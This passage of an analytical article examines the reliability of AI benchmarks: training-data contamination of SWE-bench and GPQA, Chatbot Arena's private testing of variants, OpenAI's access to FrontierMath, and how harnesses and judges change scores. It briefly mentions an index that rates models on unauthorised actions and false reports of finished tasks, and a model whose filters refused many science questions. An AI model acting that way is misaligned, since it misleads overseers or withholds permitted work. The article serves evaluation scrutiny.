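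When Ganhotra (2026) reviewed the benchmarks in November, in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, neither had been repaired with a public list of faulty tasks. OpenAI had published its overall findings on Pro but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody outside the company can recompute the rankings using only the sound tasks. Developers still report the scores, with warnings. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on Pro on its launch page for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic said on its page for Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens flagged some problems in both benchmarks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including those for private tests such as Cursor's CursorBench.

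### Soofi S and the reworded GPQA questions

SWE-bench answers reached the training data because the benchmark and the data drew on the same public projects. The developers added the GPQA Diamond questions to the training data because they misread a label.

The top score on Vals AI's archived *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard is 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. But the test still distinguishes between smaller models, particularly base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

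Soofi S is a base model of this kind. A consortium of German research institutions and companies built it with government funding and trained it on about 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English and German text. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) originally reported a GPQA Diamond score of 43.4%. That was 10.1 points above Olmo 3 32B, the next-best of the open-source models in their main comparison, and 9.6 above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. They later revised the report to disclose that the questions had been in the training data.

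The source was QA-base, a dataset of paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. Many benchmarks have separate training and test questions, and it is legitimate to train a model on the training questions. Droste and colleagues compare their approach to the paraphrased benchmark data behind Olmo 3 and to the synthetic data that Nvidia generated from benchmarks for Nemotron 3. But GPQA has no training portion. All its questions are in a single file set, which carries Hugging Face's default label, "train". The software that assembled QA-base selected data by this label, so it took the whole test. The same mistake added three other benchmarks to the dataset, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, though the report on Soofi S does not use them for evaluation.

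QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the late training phase, but the developers repeated it ten times. During that phase, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data was introduced. Scores on the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 9.0 points in the same period, and scores on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 18.3, so the 11.1-point rise on GPQA Diamond did not stand out. The developers learned of the problem only when outsiders inspected the dataset.

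Droste and colleagues write that they removed GPQA Diamond from every table and figure, but their revised report still lists the 43.4% score in both main results tables. They also still call the score particularly strong and attribute it mainly to the reasoning data in the late training phase.

### What GPQA added to the aggregate

Soofi S's ten-point lead over Olmo was on GPQA Diamond, not on the overall score. Soofi S answered 86 questions correctly, 20 more than Olmo's 66. If GPQA had carried 20% of the weight in the English aggregate, this lead would have added 0.20 × 10.1 = 2.0 points, or 72% of Soofi S's 2.8-point lead on that aggregate in the results table.

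However, the 20% probably belongs to a whole group of benchmarks that included GPQA. The developers called this group "held-out" and withdrew it in the revision. Their report gives two figures for the overall lead over Olmo, 2.8 points in the table and 1.5 in the text. Suppose that the table still includes the group, with weight w, and the text leaves it out. Soofi S led Olmo by 8.3 points on the group, so

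2.8 = 8.3w + 1.5(1 − w),

which gives w = 1.3/6.8 = 0.19. The comparison with Nemotron leads to almost the same answer. There the report gives overall leads of 1.8 and 0.6 points, and Soofi S was 6.7 points ahead on the group, so w = 1.2/6.1 = 0.20. The agreement suggests that this is the correct explanation, although the developers say that the aggregates in the table exclude GPQA.

On this reading, dropping the group removes 46% of the lead over Olmo and 67% of the lead over Nemotron. GPQA accounts for only part of that reduction, because the group's score differs from the GPQA score, so the group must include other tests. If GPQA made up half the group, undoing the entire 11.1-point rise would lower the English aggregate by about 1.1 points. Part of the rise may also be real, since the model was improving on other tests. The contamination therefore exaggerated Soofi S's lead, but Soofi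 S would probably still be ahead without it.

Removing GPQA for every model is a fair way to compare them, but it is not a full leave-one-origin-out test, because QA-base also contained paraphrased training questions from other benchmarks. Those questions do not reveal test answers, but they teach a model the tests' style and subject matter. A full test would drop every benchmark with questions in QA-base and check whether Soofi S still led. It might, since Olmo and Nemotron trained on similar material.

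### Two routes into the training data

A developer can fix the GPQA contamination by removing QA-base, correcting it and retraining, and the Soofi team has released a corrected version. Any model trained on the earlier version has the same contamination, so a single mislabelled file could raise the GPQA scores of several models that appear to be independent. The SWE-bench answers are much harder to remove because they come from popular projects that developers have good reason to include in a coding model's training data, and the fixes also appear in release notes, discussions and later versions of the code. Deleting the benchmark's own files would leave most of those copies in place.

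The usual defence is to remove text that matches the test from the training data. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 evaluation datasets*, for example, lists the test sets, including GPQA Diamond, to screen out when preparing the later training stages of a small model. Such filters commonly look for n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, and discard any training document that shares a long enough sequence with a test question.

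This method can miss reworded questions. Suppose a test asks, "A ball falls from a height of 20 metres. Ignoring air resistance, how long does it take to reach the ground?" A paraphrase might read, "Neglecting drag, find the time an object needs to drop 20 metres." The answer is the same, but the longest word sequence they share is "20 metres". A filter that looked for two-word matches would catch the paraphrase, but would also discard nearly every other text that mentions 20 metres. A German translation might not share even those two words. Comparing meanings instead of words catches more paraphrases, but the filter must then distinguish a reworded question from a different question on the same topic.

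This limits one of the Soofi team's remedies. Droste and colleagues now check every dataset against a list of which portions are safe to use, and they screen the final training mixture for n-gram overlap with their tests. The list would have kept GPQA out, but the n-gram screen might well have missed the paraphrases.

### Detection when the training data is secret

Outsiders could find the GPQA questions because the Soofi team had published its training data. Most leading developers do not publish theirs, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour.

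Rerunning a benchmark does not reveal whether a model has memorised the answers. Epoch AI compared developers' self-reported GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. This is good evidence that developers rarely exaggerate their results, but memorised answers would raise both scores equally.

Memory probes like OpenAI's can be used on closed models, but a negative result is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test questions. The model may refuse to recite a text, or it may have learned the answer without the wording, which is more likely if it was trained on paraphrases. A positive result can also mislead if the prompts give away part of the answer. To estimate the error rates, researchers would need to test the probe on some models known to have trained on the questions and some known not to have. OpenAI probed commercial models and published no such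 calibration.

Another approach compares questions that resemble the training data with questions that do not. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found performance gaps of 32 to 62.5% between the most and least familiar problems in two coding benchmarks. But familiar problems may be easier, so the gap does not directly measure contamination. The comparison also requires access to the training data or a good substitute.

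A newer benchmark can provide a similar contrast. Soofi S beat Olmo by 10.8 points on HumanEval and 7.4 on MBPP, two long-established coding tests, but trailed it by 1.1 on LBPP, which Droste and colleagues describe as contamination-aware. Familiarity with the older tests would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in the skills the tests require, and the report has no evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

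Comparing scores on public and held-out questions is the best check on a closed model, because it requires no access to the training data and works even if the model trained on reworded questions. Its error rates depend on the number of questions. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public and 858 held-out tasks. For a model that solves about 80% of each, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.0 points from chance alone. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm should suspect contamination when the gap exceeds 3.9 points. This assumes that the two sets are equally difficult and that the held-out tasks have not leaked. The comparison would also miss contamination that raised both scores, which could happen if the model had learned from the public history of all the projects involved.

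With a small benchmark, even large contamination effects can go undetected. Suppose GPQA Diamond could be compared with a private set of another 198 questions of the same difficulty. At Soofi S's level of performance, the gap between the two scores would have to reach about 9.6 points to count as evidence of contamination at a 5% false-alarm rate. If contamination caused the whole rise from 32.3% to 43.4%, the test would still miss it more than a third of the time. Testing more models also makes a false alarm more likely. With 16 uncontaminated models and independent errors, the chance of at least one would be 56%.

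## Chatbot Arena, private testing and funding by ranked companies

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, has no fixed set of questions for models to memorise. Visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Its ranking influences press coverage and investment, and some prediction markets use it to settle bets. The main disputes are over which results companies may keep private and, since 2025, who funds the site.

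### From votes to a ranking

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In terms of ratings R,

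P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A model rated 1,300 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, or odds of 1.78 to 1. If the second model has the same advantage over a third, the odds multiply to 3.16 to 1, and the first should beat the third 76% of the time. The Arena can thus rank models that have never been compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common and visitors' questions stay similar.

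By June 2026 visitors had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026). That many votes cancel out individual quirks, but they don't correct for tastes that most voters share or gaps in what they ask about. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

The Arena can correct a shared bias that it can measure. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that its software had turned into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that neither counts towards the models' strengths any longer.

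### Private variants and unequal exposure

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed outside audit of the Arena. Its authors come from Cohere, which makes language models, and from six universities and research institutes. They analysed records of about two million battles among 243 models from 42 providers. The Arena had removed unreleased models from its public data, so the researchers ran 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it.

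The researchers used the models' answers about their identity to attribute 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. This method can misattribute models. Seven of the 27 attributed to Meta identified themselves as Llama only one to four times each, and another company's model built on Llama might have given the same answer. But the Arena did not dispute the count in its published reply.

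A company could see the results of its private tests and publish only the model it chose. The Arena also showed models from some companies far more often than models from others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

Frequent appearances narrow a rating's margin of error and give the company more of the visitors' prompts, but they do not raise the rating by themselves. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weights models shared 29.7%. Old prompts are useful preparation because some recur. In one sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word the following month.

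To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with the same budget, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They tested the models on ArenaHard, which consists of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores on MMLU were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, and the researchers conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. MMLU is a poor test of that conclusion because it is a multiple-choice knowledge test and would not register an improvement in conversation. A second set of chat prompts from another source would have been more informative.

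The audit also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. Retiring models can affect the rankings if visitors' questions later change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed was enough to reorder the final ranking. The researchers chose models whose strengths differed sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how much it affected real rankings. Retirement was somewhat more common among open-weights models (88%) and fully open models (89%) than among proprietary ones (80%).

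### The best of many variants

Publishing only the best result inflates a rating even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants and each measured rating has an independent, normally distributed error. If Φ(x) is the probability that one rating is less than x standard errors above the true value, the probability that all ten are is Φ(x)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, which gives x = 1.50. The highest of the ten ratings therefore has a 50% chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors too high.

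For n votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of β is about 2/√n. One unit of β is 400/ln 10 ≈ 174 points, so the standard error of the rating is about 347/√n points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. The Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes per model and says that models typically get more.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
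|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, to the real Arena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The gap is only 1.1 times its standard error, so it is ordinary noise, but a company that published only the higher rating would still gain four places.

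Further votes on the chosen variant reduce this bias but do not remove it while the early votes still count. If the top-rated of ten variants keeps its first 1,000 votes and collects 2,000 more, the early votes are a third of the total, so the excess of 17 points falls to about 6. Getting it below 2 points would take about 7,500 new votes. Discarding the early votes removes the bias, because the new votes played no part in the choice. The rating's typical total error in this example is about 8 points whether the early votes are kept or discarded, because discarding them leaves a smaller, noisier sample. But if they are kept, the error tends to favour the companies that tested the most variants.

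Voters may also prefer one variant to another, and new votes would confirm that part of the gain. The researchers submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is 2.2 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In that case, the higher rating fairly reflects how voters see that version, but it is misleading if the company releases a different one.

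### Llama 4 Maverick

According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private variants and then, in April 2025, made one public, which took second place on the leaderboard. The entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the Maverick model that Meta released for public download.

The Arena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and arranged to rank the downloadable version separately.

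Maverick's rating was a compromised source because voters had judged a customised version of the model, but readers took the rating to be for the version Meta had released. More votes, even with the early ones discarded, would only have measured the customised version more precisely, so the only remedy was to test the released model.

### The Arena's reply

LMArena responded to the audit in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its best objection is to the estimated size of the selection effect. The audit originally claimed that private testing could add 100 points, based on a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. For ten variants to produce that gain, their ratings would need a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times the error from 1,000 votes. The revised audit simulates individual votes and estimates a gain of about 50 points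 for 20 variants, although its summary of findings still has the old figure.

The Arena estimates a gain of 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the 14 points in the table, which leaves out tied votes even though they make ratings more precise. The Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the estimate comes from simulating identical submissions, so it excludes any gain from picking a variant that voters really prefer. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points in the variants' scores. If each variant had 1,000 votes, about 8 of the 50 points would be luck and 42 would reflect real differences in appeal. The Arena considers it good that testing helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable when the company sells the same model it tested and voters' preferences match its users' needs.

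The objection to the training experiment is also valid. The audit's headline gain of 112%, a relative rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, and not on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate at 98.6% with Arena rankings, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations.

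The Arena is right that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, but this does not answer the criticism. A company that publishes the higher of two ratings exploits exactly this kind of noise.

The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. The Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. The audit counts models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones, and its figures for the two groups, 29.7% and 8.9%, add up to 38.6%, close to the Arena's number.

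The Arena also denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. Its rules, published in March 2024 by LMSYS, the group then running the site, described anonymous tests of unreleased models, with private results and the option to withdraw, so private testing was not secret (LMSYS, 2024). But in its reply the Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old one had not. The Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were the audit's own experiments. All providers may have had the same right to test, but a laboratory that did not know it could enter several variants was unlikely to do so.

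The Arena explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This accounts for much of the sampling imbalance without favouritism, but the leading companies still get the most data.

### Rules since the audit

In May 2025 the Arena introduced a "provisional" label for new models. According to LMArena (2025), the label applied only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, and it stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. A company could therefore test ten variants with 1,000 votes each, gain about 17 points, and avoid the label. In September the Arena replaced this rule with a "preliminary" label for every model it had tested anonymously. The new rule covers more models but is vaguer, since the label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes.

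Neither policy says that the Arena discards the early votes when it removes the label. The Arena can do so. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, and gave no reason in its changelog.

Other changes address the criticism more directly. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the Arena has given less weight since July 2025 to battles between models that appear often. It also now keeps a public list of retired models. A company that wants a score at launch, before the model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, the Arena removes the score, so the rule would have covered a case like Maverick's.

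The Arena did not adopt the audit's two main recommendations, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit each company to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. Companies may still test as many as the Arena has capacity for, and up to four in five battles can include an unreleased model. A company cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but it can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. The public record therefore still leaves out the variants that did badly.

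The Arena has also become less open about its data. In May 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises only "a fraction" of the data but still says that anyone can audit the ranking. Outsiders can use a fraction of the votes to check that the published code works, but not that the full set of votes produces the published ranking.

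### Customers and investors

The Arena became a company in 2025. Bort (2026), in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, reports that it raised $100 million that May at a valuation of $600 million, and another $150 million the following January at $1.7 billion. The venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment fund led the second round. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors, with Andreessen Horowitz and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell among the others.

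The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service the company launched in September 2025. It sells detailed analyses of visitors' feedback to businesses and to the developers whose models the Arena ranks. Annualised revenue grew from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June. The market research firm Sacra describes the pricing as consumption-based, so the Arena earns more when customers run more evaluations. If those evaluations include tests of unreleased variants, the cap the audit recommended would reduce the Arena's revenue.

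The Arena is therefore a conflicted source, and it is expanding from measuring popularity to measuring safety. In October it launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models on how often they take unauthorised actions, misattribute information or falsely report that they have finished a task. The company said in its funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party for such tests and that the Arena is taking on this role, as quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

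A conflict of interest is a reason to check a source, not evidence that its results are biased. Fees for the Arena's paid service cannot explain the private testing in the audit, which took place at least five months before the service began. One way to check for bias is to see whether paying customers' models rank higher on the Arena than their results elsewhere would predict, while other companies' models do not. This requires a list of customers. Another is to recompute the ranking from the raw votes and see whether the Arena's filters helped its customers. This requires every vote, including those the filters removed. The choice of filters could matter, because in July 2025 one filter, for repeated prompts, was removing about 10% of all votes.

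The critics have a conflict of interest too. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, where its Command A model ranked 19th when the audit appeared, according to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*. Singh and colleagues disclose that some of them had submitted models and that this experience prompted the study. The Arena agrees that companies may test several variants in private and publish only the one they release, so the study's central finding does not depend on the critics' neutrality.

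## FrontierMath and tests that developers fund or run

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Unlike Chatbot Arena, it has an answer key, and OpenAI, which paid for most of the problems, holds most of the solutions. Epoch AI built the benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians and launched it in November 2024. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a large number or a symbolic expression. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems.

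### OpenAI's funding and access

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its model o3 with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. A new version of the benchmark's paper, dated the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. In January a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented the group from naming OpenAI, or revealing its access to the data, until around the o3 launch. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

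Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the statements. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI admitted that it had not done so systematically.

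OpenAI could therefore test its models on FrontierMath as often as it liked, while its rivals had to rely on Epoch AI's runs. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could still use its FrontierMath scores to choose between training methods, which would improve its results even if it never trained on the problems.

### Two scores for o3

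Epoch AI could not check o3's 25% score on FrontierMath when OpenAI announced it, because the holdout set was unfinished and the model was not yet public. After o3's release in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing time, and its score came from 180 problems, while Epoch AI's came from 290. The choice of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A quarter of the 180 problems is 45, so if the 290 included all 180 and o3 solved none of the other 110, it would still have scored 45/290 = 15.5%.

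The model had also changed. BusinessGhana reported that ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, had tested a prerelease version of o3 and said that every released version was smaller. As with Llama 4 Maverick, different systems had the same name.

### What the holdout can detect

Results from later models test more directly whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores. By 2026 FrontierMath had 290 private problems in its main set, Tiers 1–3, and 48 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch AI holds out. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* does the same for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro.

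| Model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest. Chance alone gives this gap a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so the gap would have to reach about 15 points to count as evidence of contamination at a 5% false-alarm rate. Epoch AI is right that the gap is not statistically significant, but the test is weak. If access to the solutions added 10 points on those 237 problems, it would raise the overall score by 8 points, and this comparison would miss the effect about three times in four.

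On Tier 4 both models did much better on the held-out problems. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was no evidence of overfitting. However, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, which suggests that the held-out problems are easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide an advantage that the models have on the other problems. Google's and Anthropic's models would make a useful comparison, because neither company has the solutions to either group. If their models also score about 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the difference in difficulty explains the gap.

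Even a large, well-matched holdout probably wouldn't address the commenters' concern about training methods. If OpenAI chose a method because it raised scores on the known problems, that method would likely help with similar held-out problems too.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

At launch, Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final count after the revision of 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the main set, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%, about eight times the original estimate.

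These errors limited how high a model could score. If all 128 faulty problems in the main set had been unsolvable, the maximum would have been 172 out of 300, or 57%, 7 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's score. The real maximum was probably higher, since some errors may not have affected the answer.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the revision raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's models had not memorised the answer key, because a model that had memorised it would have repeated the wrong answers and lost marks when Epoch AI corrected them. Epoch AI could test this properly by counting how often each company's models had given the wrong official answers. If OpenAI's models gave those answers far more often than other models did, greater mathematical ability could not explain the difference.

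The clearest effects of the funding so far are OpenAI's privileged access and the late disclosure. There is no evidence that the funding made Epoch AI's scoring more generous to OpenAI, and the o3 result suggests it did not. Epoch AI also discloses that xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4, which received an unflattering score of 2% on Tier 4.

### Why honest scores differ

Developers can get higher scores than independent testers without cheating, because they know which settings suit their models. The harness can matter most. In July 2026, for example, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize used a harness that had the same minimal interface for every company's model, discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long.

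OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the comparison is unsound because Opus 5's score came from ARC Prize's non-public games. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all API users if testers report the settings and cost, but he ruled out harnesses built specifically for the benchmark.

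ARC Prize has since run OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on the non-public games. Its standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself, and its "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
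|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At maximum effort, the choice of harness accounts for a 36-point gap between scores from the same tester, model and games. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the standard harness but less than one point with the adapter, so a fixed correction can't convert one set of scores into the other. ARC Prize now reports both sets. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the adapter is closer to how customers use them.

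Scores also depend on the number of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight at least once, so its score is 13% for a single run and 17% if a success in either run counts. The difference can be much larger with more attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

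Testers must also decide how to score refusals. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published two GPQA Diamond scores for the model: 93.18% when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first score is partly Opus's, while the second shows what a customer without the Opus fallback would get but is a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows.

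Independent scores can also be too low for technical reasons. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on Tier 4, 8 of the 48 attempts hit API errors, which usually counted as wrong answers. Grok 4 solved one problem, but it could have solved as many as nine (19%) without the errors. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because models were reaching it more often.

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish. If two equally good models each win five of ten benchmarks by luck, either developer can truthfully publish a chart with five wins and no losses.

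### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

Leaving a benchmark out can also make a comparison fairer. In July 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, released Grok 4.5, a model it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. It excluded its own benchmark, CursorBench, from the results in the announcement. Cursor explained in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. The company removed the snapshot from the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark. However, the caption on Cursor's product page still lists CursorBench among Grok 4.5's results.

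Removing the snapshot still leaves Grok 4.5 with an advantage, because CursorBench takes its tasks from real sessions in Cursor's editor and the model's training data included trillions of tokens from developers' work in the same product. This training may make the model more useful to Cursor's customers, but a high CursorBench score would then be a poor guide to how well it works in other tools.

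Cursor, which owns CursorBench, now has a direct stake in the results because SpaceX controls both Cursor and Grok, according to IDC (2026). Cursor has since reported that Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on the updated CursorBench 4.1. Epoch AI takes its CursorBench results from Cursor's public leaderboard, so matching scores on the two sites are a single measurement.

The Grok 4.5 announcement also mixes scores from different testers. For two other benchmarks, Cursor used its rivals' self-reported scores, and for a third it ran GPT-5.5 itself. Footnotes disclose this too, but anyone who copies only the numbers into an aggregate loses that information.

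### Test makers that sell training data

A test maker can have a stake in the results without owning a model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* criticises companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models on private tests. Its main example is Scale AI, which lists OpenAI and Cohere as customers. Such a company could design tests that suit its clients' models, or favour those models unintentionally if the same people write the training examples and judge the answers.

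The critics simulated the unintentional kind of bias. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of two data companies, and each generated answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one model on each set of answers, then had GPT-4o and Claude each compare the two trained models on 805 new prompts. The model trained on Claude's answers won 49.3% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 60.9% when Claude did. Its Elo rating was 7 points below the other model's with GPT-4o as judge and 81 points above it with Claude.

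The choice of judge can therefore change a ranking even when nobody leaks a question. This result does not establish which judge was biased, since the trained models may really have differed in quality. Language models may also be poor substitutes for human annotators, who differ more from one another than repeated runs of a single model do.

The critics accept the usual reply that private questions resist leakage, and the contamination of SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond shows why this matters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on non-public tasks for the same reason. But a test maker can keep questions secret without selling training data. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI laboratories, but its policy gives sponsors no access to the non-public tasks and excludes staff with a personal interest in a laboratory from decisions about its results.

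*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* proposes that test makers disclose their financial ties and separate the two businesses, as financial firms must. Disclosure would help readers judge the risk of favouritism, but it would not have prevented the bias in the simulation, where both companies acted in good faith. Using separate annotators for training and testing would address that bias more directly.

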